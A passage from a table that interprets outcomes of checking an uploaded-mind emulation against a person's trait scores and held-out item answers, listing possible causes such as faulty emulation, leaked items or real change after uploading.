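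| Trait scores and item-specific answers both match | Stronger evidence, because the emulation also reproduces personal details | Useful evidence from the held-out items, provided nobody leaked them |
| Trait scores match but item-specific answers do not | Broad resemblance only, or too few held-out items | What a fitted emulation would usually produce |
| Trait scores fail straight after uploading | Faulty emulation, inflated baseline, or change before the scan or during uploading | The same causes, but the builder probably did not fit the trait scores successfully |
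| Trait scores match at first but fail later | Real change after uploading, or a fault that develops over time | The same causes, or a fitted match that did not last |
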